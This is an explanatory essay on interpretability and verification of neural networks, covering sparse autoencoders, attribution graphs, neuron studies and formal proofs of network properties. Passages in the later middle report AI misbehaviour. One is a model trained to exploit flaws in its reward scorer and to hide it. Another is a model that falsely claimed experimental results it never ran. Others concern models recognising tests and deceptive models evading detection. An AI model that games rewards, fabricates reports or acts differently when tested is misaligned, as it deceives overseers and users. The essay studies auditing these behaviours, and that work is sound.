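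On average, slightly more of the model's heuristics were relevant to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but those heuristics gave the correct answer less support. A knowledge engineer could not have fixed these mistakes by adding a missing rule.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later found more order in a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant internal activity from that question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. When they copied activity from 6 + 8 into a question about months, it tended to answer February.

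Just 28 neurons in one layer account for most of that layer's contribution to addition, and disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Each responds at regular intervals, such as every fifth or tenth number, and the neurons that share an interval together compute where the sum falls within it. Nikankin and colleagues would probably have classed many of these neurons as heuristics. The two studies may partly describe the same mechanism, because a neuron that looks like a crude rule of thumb by itself can be part of a systematic method.

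A model's accuracy still depends on how a problem is written. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B solved 97% of multiplication problems written as computer code, 75% of those written in symbols and 65% of those told as stories. A shared core of neurons was important in all three forms. When the model failed on a problem in symbols, the researchers copied those neurons' activity from a successful run of the same problem in another form. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and at least 80% of the failed multiplications.

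They conclude that the failures come mostly from different activity in shared neurons, not from separate mechanisms. The repairs are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the activity copied from a successful run may already contain the right answer.

These models are small and old by current standards, and larger ones may add differently. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general mechanism like the one Feucht and colleagues found is a reason to trust a model on new examples, provided the model keeps using the mechanism and the mechanism controls the output. The questions about months show why the second condition is needed. Asked which month comes twenty months after October, the model could compute the correct sum, 30, and still fail to convert it to June. In tests on month questions the model had answered wrongly, the correct sum was present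 63% of the time.

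## Can extracted features give a faithful account of a model's rules?

Researchers know in advance which methods a model might use for arithmetic, but they don't know this for most of what a model does. An engineer who wants to know why a model recommended a drug must first find out which patterns the model uses. Since 2023, most attempts to find such patterns have begun by extracting features, which are directions in a network's internal activity that respond to some recognisable pattern in the input.

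### Why researchers looked beyond single neurons

Neurons are the obvious place to start, since a network has a fixed number of them and each outputs a single value. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous one in an image-recognition network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) describes two discouraging results from 2023. Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model on how well a person could explain them, and the median score was 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project had a language model write the explanations and found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

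The usual explanation is superposition. A network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that runs across many neurons. With two neurons, for example, activity is a point in a plane, which has room for three feature directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activity measures 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the other two. Setting negative values to zero therefore recovers all three features correctly. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, each measures only 0.5.

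The arrangement works as long as few features are active at once, which is usually the case because any one text mentions only a few of the things it could. Thousands of neurons allow far more directions that are nearly at right angles, and these interfere much less than the three in the plane. But a person who looks at one neuron sees a mixture of every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

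### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the model's activity at one point in a text, a list of numbers *x*, and rewrites it as

*x* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ + *b* + *error*

Each *d* is a feature's direction, and each *f* is that feature's activation on this input, which is zero or positive. The directions and the constant *b* are the same for every input. The error is the part of *x* that the features don't reproduce. To compute the activations, the autoencoder multiplies *x* by a set of weights, adds a constant to each result and sets the negative ones to zero.

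Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to look for. Training adjusts its weights and directions to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

Here *x̂* is the reconstruction, meaning the sum without the error. The first part of the loss is the squared size of the error, so a more accurate reconstruction lowers it. The second part penalizes activation, which pushes most features to zero. Suppose activating a feature with strength 2 would reduce the squared error by 0.5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 and the feature is worth using. If λ is 0.3, the penalty is 0.6 and training will tend to leave the feature off. Developers also restrict the length of each direction, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

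The penalty also makes even useful activations smaller than they should be. Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes two. TopK keeps only the *k* largest activations, and JumpReLU removes any activation below a threshold learned for that feature. The autoencoders used in that paper have tens of thousands of features or more, with hundreds active at a time.

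The result is a list of numbered, unnamed directions. To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held this feature at a high value, the model described itself as the bridge.

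An account built this way can be wrong because the features don't reproduce the activity or because a label doesn't fit its feature. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) tests for the first problem by feeding *x̂* into the rest of the model in place of *x* and comparing the outputs.

### Linking features into paths

A list of active features corresponds roughly to the facts in R1's working memory, but it doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Researchers use transcoders for that. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activity at one point, whereas a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input using a few features. Researchers substitute transcoders for the model's feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, to get a replacement model whose steps are features.

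They then draw an attribution graph for one prompt. Its nodes are the words or word fragments of the prompt, the active features and the possible next words. A link's strength is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the activation of the node it starts from and *w* is the weight connecting the two nodes. For example, a Texas feature with activation 3, connected by a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", would add 1.5 to that second feature. The program discards the weakest links so that a person can read the graph.

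Anthropic published the best-known graphs, of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in March 2025. When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". To test this account, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, and it answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a plausible diagram, because the graph correctly predicted the effect of a change before anyone made it.

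The same researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a smaller model with 18 layers, their best replacement model chose the same next word as the original only half the time. Each graph therefore includes error nodes, which make up the difference between the two models on that prompt but don't explain it. A person needed a few hours to read one graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates part of this reading, though only for 15 graphs from one model.

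Researchers can measure how well a graph predicts the effects of such changes. *DifFRACT* (2026) did this for image generators by switching off features one at a time in the original model. The graphs' ranking of features by importance had a median correlation of 0.57 to 0.69 with the ranking by actual effect, where 1 is a perfect match. An engineer could use such a graph to decide where to look first, but not to predict the effect of each change reliably.

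### Rules for attention

A transformer's attention layers determine which earlier words influence the current one. Most attribution graphs record where the model attended but don't explain why. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) investigates why, and its descriptions are much closer to written rules. The study used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

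In an attention head, the current position has a query, and that position and every earlier one have keys. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position gets, and the total attention is always 1. Each position contributes content, called its value, in proportion to the attention it receives. Friedman and colleagues described the head's input and output as features from sparse autoencoders, which gave them two scores for a possible rule. The attention score measures how strongly a feature at the current position attends to a feature at an earlier one. The value score measures how much that earlier feature raises or lowers a given output feature.

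If the value score and the attention score are both high, the result is a skip-gram rule. For example, one feature in the first layer activates at "then" when "If" came earlier, with any words in between. Its value score for "If" is 0.139, and the attention score between "then" and "If" is 0.132.

If the attention score is high but the value score is low or negative, the result is an absence rule. For example, another first-layer feature activates at "com" after "://" and seems to detect the ends of web addresses, but it is suppressed when "twitter" appears in the text. This happens because "com" attends more strongly to "twitter" (0.097) than to "://" (0.079), and "twitter" has a slightly negative value score, so its presence draws attention away from "://". The full rule is therefore closer to "the end of a web address, unless the text mentions Twitter".

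In a counting rule, the output depends on how often something appears. For example, one feature tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times.

The autoencoder for the head's input had 24,576 features, which gives about 604 million possible pairs for each output feature. The researchers narrowed these to 10,000 by taking the 100 earlier-position features with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 current-position features with the highest attention scores. They ranked these pairs in two ways. The simpler method multiplied the two scores, which gives 0.018 for "If … then". The other attached a multiplier of 1 to each pair and measured, on a small set of texts, how much the output feature would change if that multiplier changed slightly. With the second ranking, fewer rules were enough to catch most of the cases in which a feature was active, but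 they also produced more false alarms.

The researchers tested the rules on 100 features from every head. They predicted that a feature would be active if any rule matched the text. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. The fit was worse in later layers, which also needed more rules. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the underlying features may be part of the reason. Rules for later layers also have to refer to the outputs of earlier layers, so they become longer and harder to express in words.

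A hundred rules for one feature is still a lot to read. MYCIN covered its whole subject with about 500 rules, and XCON's engineers had trouble with 6,200. Each autoencoder for a head's output had 2,048 features, so at 100 rules per feature, the attention layers of this small and obsolete model could need about 29 million rules.

The test was also fairly easy. Half the texts were the ones that activated a feature most strongly, and the other half were random texts that did not activate it at all. A random text rarely resembles a real case, so a rule that is much too broad can still pass. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this design favours recall (catching the real cases) over precision (avoiding false ones).

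Their most useful finding concerns the absence rules, which appeared in over a quarter of first-layer features and more often in higher layers. The usual way of labelling features tends to miss these rules. Somebody who reads the passages that activate the web-address feature will see web addresses and have no reason to ask about Twitter. To check that the suppression was real, the researchers added one to four copies of the distractor word to the beginning of texts that activated first-layer features. The average activation fell further with each copy. In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the passages that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, so a label that omits the exception would often be wrong.

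These rules are readable enough that a program could compare them, much as ONCOCIN's checker compared doses. But only the "if" side is in words, and only in the first layer, where each feature corresponds to particular words. The "then" side is a numbered feature that somebody has to label from examples. The method also assumes that a single feature at each position determines the attention, and it omits the feed-forward layers.

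### What the methods have helped people find

If features reveal something true about a model, they should help investigators find faults they did not already know about. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers, such as a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, and to hide this behavior. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other tools. The fourth team, which failed, had access to neither the model's internals nor the training data, which the successful teams searched. The experiment supports giving auditors more access, but it is unclear how much features contributed to the teams' success.

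Sparse autoencoders are awkward to use on long conversations. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. The company's research fellows averaged the model's activity over a whole turn before extracting features. When a model gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the ordinary features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about incorrect answers to puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a description 77% of the time. The ordinary features were better for picking out one turn from ten (95% against 74%), because they recorded its exact words.

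Anthropic now also uses a method that explains a model's activity in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe the original's activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct that activity from the description. In an automated test, AI agents with this tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

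Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows what the method can add on a current large model. Someone had asked an early version of the model to improve the computer opponent in a browser game. The model could not run code, but it wrote that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs". The description of its internal activity at those words included the phrase "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". Descriptions like this could help settle whether misleading write-ups, such as those in Epoch AI's research test, were deliberate.

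A description is still weak evidence on its own. It could be partly invented, because training rewards it for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings by other methods. The examples in the system card also came from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how often the method misses a fabrication or reports one that did not happen.

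OpenAI has tried making the model itself easier to read. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues described small transformers trained with nearly all their weights set to zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The parts needed for a simple task were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. When the model had to close a string in Python code, for example, one neuron detected a quotation mark, another distinguished single from double marks, and an attention head copied the type of mark to the end of the string.

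In a task about nested brackets, the researchers saw that the model averaged a signal over the whole text. They correctly predicted that long lists would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Knowledge engineers could likewise find a fault in a rule base by reading it, before any user encountered the problem. But models that can be read this way need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way soon.

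### How much the features leave out

Sparse autoencoders do not reliably find the same features twice. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activity from Llama 3 8B, changing only their random starting values. The autoencoders shared only about 30% of their 131,072 features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible. Two engineers who interviewed the same expert would also have written different rules, but they would have known that they were choosing a description. People who extract features can easily assume that the model already contained the list.

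Garg and colleagues (2026) present contrary evidence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They argue that larger autoencoders find the same common features as smaller ones and then add rarer ones. They tested autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. Many features of the small autoencoders reappeared in all the larger ones, and autoencoders trained on different data shared the features that were common in both datasets. The two results may be compatible if common features are stable and rare ones are not. Unstable rare features would still be a problem for safety work, because the behaviour auditors most want to find is often rare.

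The error term is also larger than it looks. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model left the model predicting text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. OpenAI reported a similar figure that year for a 16-million-feature autoencoder, which reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing. Researchers often report the damage as a small rise in the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. But the last small improvements in loss take most of the training, so a small rise can mean that the features miss much of what the model learned. An attribution graph needs features at many layers, so the damage may add up.

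A more basic worry is that the methods might produce convincing features even when a model has learned nothing. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and the features got automated interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A random network still passes on some of the patterns in its input text, so a readable label is poor evidence that a model has learned to use a feature.

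In 2026 Anton Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normal ones, and 0.73 for changing a model's behaviour in an intended way, compared with 0.72. On artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features, autoencoders recovered only 9% of them while accounting for 71% of the variation. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't establish that an autoencoder has found the true features.

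Simple methods have also beaten features at practical tasks. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported an attempt to detect harmful requests. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activity fitted to labelled examples, detected them almost perfectly, even kinds of request absent from its training data. No single feature was enough. A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar requests but was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

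Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion two months earlier with AxBench, a set of tests on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The tests measured how well each method could detect a concept in text and steer a model to write about it.

| Task | Simple method | Sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting a concept (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | 0.94, from the difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.70 |
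| Steering the model (scored from 0 to 2) | 0.89, from asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.17 |

Part of the poor steering result came from how the researchers chose features. Later in 2025, Dana Arad and colleagues found that features that respond to a concept often do little to produce it in the output. When they selected features by their effect on the output instead, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with some methods that use labelled examples.

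These comparisons also involve only concepts that somebody has already named. A probe for harmful requests requires examples of harmful requests, but the auditors in Marks's experiment did not know what they were looking for. The case for using features is stronger in that situation. Success at a task wouldn't prove features faithful either, because, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out, they can be useful in a classifier without establishing what the original model computes.

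### Were single neurons readable after all?

In the autumn of 2026, several researchers reopened the question that had first led the field to features. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped discover some of the original examples, now argues that researchers misread them. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both. A neuron's positive and negative activations, called its poles, can play different roles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

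A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. From a description alone, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text.

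Random text makes this an easy test, as it did for Friedman's rules. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and its description gives the right answer for 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the description would correctly predict 95 firings and wrongly predict 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the predicted firings would be real. The actual descriptions may wrongly predict far fewer firings on ordinary text, but we can't tell from a single accuracy figure. Tigges and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

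*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, tested whether the result about weak activations holds for other models. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons matters more than the share to somebody trying to follow the computation, and the largest model needed about 20 times as many for each word or word fragment because it has so many more in total.

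Work at Anthropic supports a more limited version of the case for neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about who wrote a Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the answer "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

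In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap find that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steer models about as well as trained methods do. They also used neurons to study "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead. A regulator who tests a model only by asking it questions could therefore pass one that still holds the knowledge.

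Researchers would still need features even if neurons were readable. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that neurons in the feed-forward layers are probably free of superposition, because the interference would be too harmful there. But Linsefors expects something like it in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. If this is right, researchers can study the feed-forward layers directly but still need some way to separate features in the residual stream.

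### How far could this go?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the most prominent optimist. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he compared the goal to a brain scan for models and wanted interpretability to reliably detect most of a model's problems by 2027. The best argument for trying is that models may recognise tests, so evidence that does not depend on their answers would be valuable. In one such case, reported in the system card for Mythos 5.1, readings of the model's activity repeatedly described a conversation as a graded exercise, although neither the prompts nor the replies had mentioned graders.

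Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, expects less from interpretability. In May 2025 Nanda argued that it will not reliably find a deceptive model, and that no other known method will either. Investigators can check a deceptive plan that a reading reveals, but a reading that reveals nothing doesn't rule one out, because the plan may be in the part of the model's activity that the features fail to explain. Nanda therefore recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Lewis Smith and others, announced that the team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress.

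Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that detailed reverse-engineering can succeed. They argued in 2025 that a model's behaviour may be too complex for any explanation short enough for a person to understand. On this view, an explanation that people can follow will omit details that sometimes matter, as the label "web addresses" omitted Twitter. Researchers may be better off studying large-scale patterns in a model's activity without trying to account for every part.

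Cammarata's essay has not persuaded everyone either. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure is far below Cammarata's 90%, but the two may measure different things. Cammarata is estimating how many neurons have an identifiable job, which is little evidence that anyone can follow what billions of connections between them do together.

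## Which of the old checks work on a learned model?

Knowledge engineers checked rule bases for conflicting, redundant and missing rules. These checks compare rules, so they require a list of them. Engineers also used sensitivity analysis, which changes the facts of a case slightly to see whether the output jumps, and tested whether a system ever broke a minimum competency requirement. These two tests need only a system's inputs and outputs, so they also work on a neural network.

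| Check | What it needs | What a neural network supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict | Readable rules, and the way the engine combines them | Approximate rules, if someone extracts them, and an exact way of combining them |
| Redundancy | Rules that someone can remove one at a time | Parts that researchers can switch off, few of which match a rule |
| Missing rules | A list of the situations that need an answer | An output for every input, so no visible gaps |
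| Sensitivity | Cases to vary, and a measure of how small a change is | Both, when the inputs are numbers |
| Minimum competency | An exact statement of what the system must or must not do, and when | Outputs to test, but not the statement |

A single decision tree cannot contain conflicts or gaps, because every case follows exactly one path to one answer. But in a model that combines many trees, the trees regularly give different answers for the same case, and the program chooses one by counting votes. A neural network also combines many contributions into one total, so a conflict means something different there.

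### When a conflict is really an exception

Friedman and colleagues extracted rules from the attention heads of GPT-2 small and illustrate them with a pair about language. One rule promotes "English" if the text has mentioned a Canadian city and the current word is "speaks". Another suppresses "English" if the city is Montreal. Montreal is a Canadian city, so both rules apply in the same situation with different results, which ONCOCIN's checker would have reported as a conflict.

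The network adds the two effects. If being a Canadian city contributes 0.5 to the score for "English" and being Montreal contributes −0.7, then "Toronto … speaks" scores 0.5 and "Montreal … speaks" scores −0.2, which the feature's activation function sets to zero. Together, the two rules mean that people in Canadian cities speak English, except in Montreal. An engineer who deleted the second rule to remove the conflict would also delete that exception.

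ONCOCIN's checker handled a simple version of this problem when it allowed for default rules. A checker for a neural network would have to add up the effects before reporting anything, but the total depends on the rest of the text, so it can't be predicted from the wording of the rules alone. If a passage mentions both Toronto and Montreal, and the head divides its attention equally between them, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.15. The head then promotes "English", even if the sentence is about someone from Montreal.

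A checker that used ONCOCIN's definition would also raise many false alarms. It would report every absence rule like the one about Montreal, and these rules are common even in the first layer.

Conflict is easier to check in a model's answers. The test with pairs of questions about rivers worked without extracted rules. Somebody only had to state that a model could not correctly answer yes to both questions in a pair, much as an engineer had to tell KB-Reducer that nobody could be both a student and staff. However, the test finds contradictions only between questions that somebody thinks to pair.

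### Redundant rules and the number of pairs

One of the features that Friedman and colleagues examined responds to text about cars. Its rules include "vehicle … cruise", "vehicles … cruise" and "truck … sober". A knowledge engineer would want to merge some of these. In MYCIN, entering a rule twice inflated the certainty of its conclusion. Training a network, however, adjusts all the overlapping contributions together, so their total already allows for the overlap. Deleting one near-duplicate could make the total too low.

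The number of rules is a further problem. If researchers extracted 100 rules for each of a million features, they would have 100 million rules and about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs to compare. A rule base of 500 rules has only about 125,000 pairs. The computation might be manageable, since computers making a billion comparisons a second would finish in about two months. But if only one pair in a billion looked suspicious, people would have 5 million pairs to review, which at a minute each is about 40 years of full-time work for one person.

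ONCOCIN's checker saved effort by comparing only rules that set the same quantity. In a learned model, comparing only rules for the same feature would reduce the number of pairs to about 5 billion. But this would miss cases where one feature promotes "English" and another promotes "French", as well as anything that emerges only from a chain of rules.

### Gaps that nobody can see

ONCOCIN's table had two empty rows, for patients with low blood counts whom no rule covered. A similar table for a neural network would have no empty rows, because the network returns an output for any input in the right format. It would recommend a dose even if the training data contained nothing about such patients.

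To look for gaps, a developer therefore needs a separate list of the situations that matter. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that usually nobody has a precise definition of the inputs a network will receive in use. Most photographs of roads share something that random pixels lack, but no one can write it down as a formula. Developers usually use small regions around the training examples instead. Like COVER's search for missing rules, checking these regions cannot reveal a situation that nobody thought to include.

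### Proving what a network will never do

Minimum competency requirements have carried over best to learned models. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. An experimental version uses 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft and the two aircraft's speeds, and scores five possible instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

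The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software also wrote properties that the networks should satisfy. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Property 3 requires that a network not output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. In Rushby's terms, this is a minimum competency requirement. It is precise because each input has a physical meaning, so engineers can express "directly ahead" as a range of angles.

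A tester could try a million encounters within those ranges and still miss the one that fails. A formal proof covers all of them. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, explain one common method, bound propagation, using a network small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and the requirement is that output *y*₁ is never less than output *y*₂:

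*z*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)  and  *z*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*z*₃ = max(0, *z*₁ + 3*z*₂)  and  *z*₄ = max(0, −*z*₁ + 2*z*₂)

*y*₁ = *z*₃  and  *y*₂ = −2*z*₃ − *z*₄

The simplest form of the method works out the lowest and highest value each neuron could have. Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ both lie between 0 and 2, so *z*₃ lies between 0 and 8, and *z*₄ between 0 and 4. So *y*₁ is never below 0 and *y*₂ is never above 0, which proves, without running any cases, that the requirement holds for every possible input.

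These bounds are safe but loose. The method allows for *z*₁ and *z*₂ both being 2, which cannot happen, and *z*₃ never exceeds 6. If the requirement were that *y*₁ must not exceed 7, the calculation above would not show whether it holds. The program can then split the range of inputs and try again. When *x*₂ is between −1 and 0, *z*₁ is at most 1 and *z*₃ at most 7. When *x*₂ is between 0 and 1, *z*₂ is at most 1 and *z*₃ at most 5. The requirement holds in both halves, so it holds for the whole range. A large network may need an enormous number of splits.

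*Reluplex* (2017) introduced the program that first proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks. To prove a property, the program searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the property's conditions but breaks its requirement. Each neuron either outputs zero or passes on its total, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, and the program has to rule out nearly all of them without trying them. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, but some properties took days to check and some attempts never finished.

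*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much faster this has become. The competition checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 problems. Three programs solved all of them within the 116-second limit per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. Each counterexample is a specific encounter in which a network breaks a stated property, so engineers can examine it directly.

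### Small changes to the input

The same methods give a much stronger form of sensitivity analysis. A verification program can prove that no change to a given input, up to a set size, alters the model's answer. This property is called local robustness. For a photograph, the limit might be a change of 2 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255.

This still takes a lot of computing time. Ladner and colleagues report on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and gets 85.4% right. Using the program that won the competition, one of the organisers could prove only 60.3% of the network's answers both right and robust to changes of that size. For 14.3% of the photographs, the program had produced no result after 1,000 seconds.

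Robustness is also weak evidence that a network works well. A network that labels every photograph a cat is perfectly robust. And if two similar patients have different diseases, giving both the same diagnosis is wrong for at least one.

### How far the proofs reach

The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track. Many of the networks are tiny. On two image networks with a few million parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers), the program settled 80% of the problems. The competition's largest network has 138 million parameters. Language models can have hundreds of billions, as Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues note in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*.

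The other obstacle is stating what to prove, and a faster program would not remove it. Dolcetti and colleagues observe that properties are harder to define for generated text than for a choice among a few classes. Neither "the model never gives dangerous medical advice" nor "the user has described a medical emergency" is a range of numbers.

Researchers partly avoid this in one set of problems in the competition. The problems concern questions like "Am I talking to a robot?", which a chatbot should answer truthfully. A language model turns each question into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters then decides whether it is a question of this kind. The researchers generated rewordings of each question and found the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained them all. The task is to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Such a proof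 does not cover the language model or any rewording that falls outside the box.

The verification programs also make mistakes. In 2026, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. The organisers look for such errors by testing the programs on networks whose correct answers they already know, including some with hidden counterexamples. The Savoie researchers planted faults in GIBUS for much the same reason. In the longer term, the organisers want each program to produce a proof that other software can check.

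One result suggests that verification tools are becoming easier to build. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to write a verification program called Vibecheck in two months, and it came second.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Bound propagation treats a network as a long calculation and doesn't use the calculation's purpose. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a network does its task. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

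The networks had learned a simple method. The head attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could run a network on every one. Doing so proves its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. They then wrote shorter proofs that relied on their explanation. One considers only inputs with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst about the rest.

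| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Use the separate roles of the network's parts | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use most of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee falls because the explanation leaves out parts of the network, and a proof has to assume that those parts do as much harm as possible. If ten unexplained parts could each shift a score by 1, their effects might largely cancel in practice, but the proof must allow for a shift of 10. Gross and colleagues identify the growth of these worst-case errors as a key obstacle. The growth would probably be much worse in a model with many layers.

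Even a weak guarantee can help measure how faithfully an explanation describes a network's mechanism. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess any such explanation by how tight a guarantee it supports and how short the proof is. A guarantee covers every input, unlike a test of feature labels against random text, so a vague explanation produces a poor guarantee.

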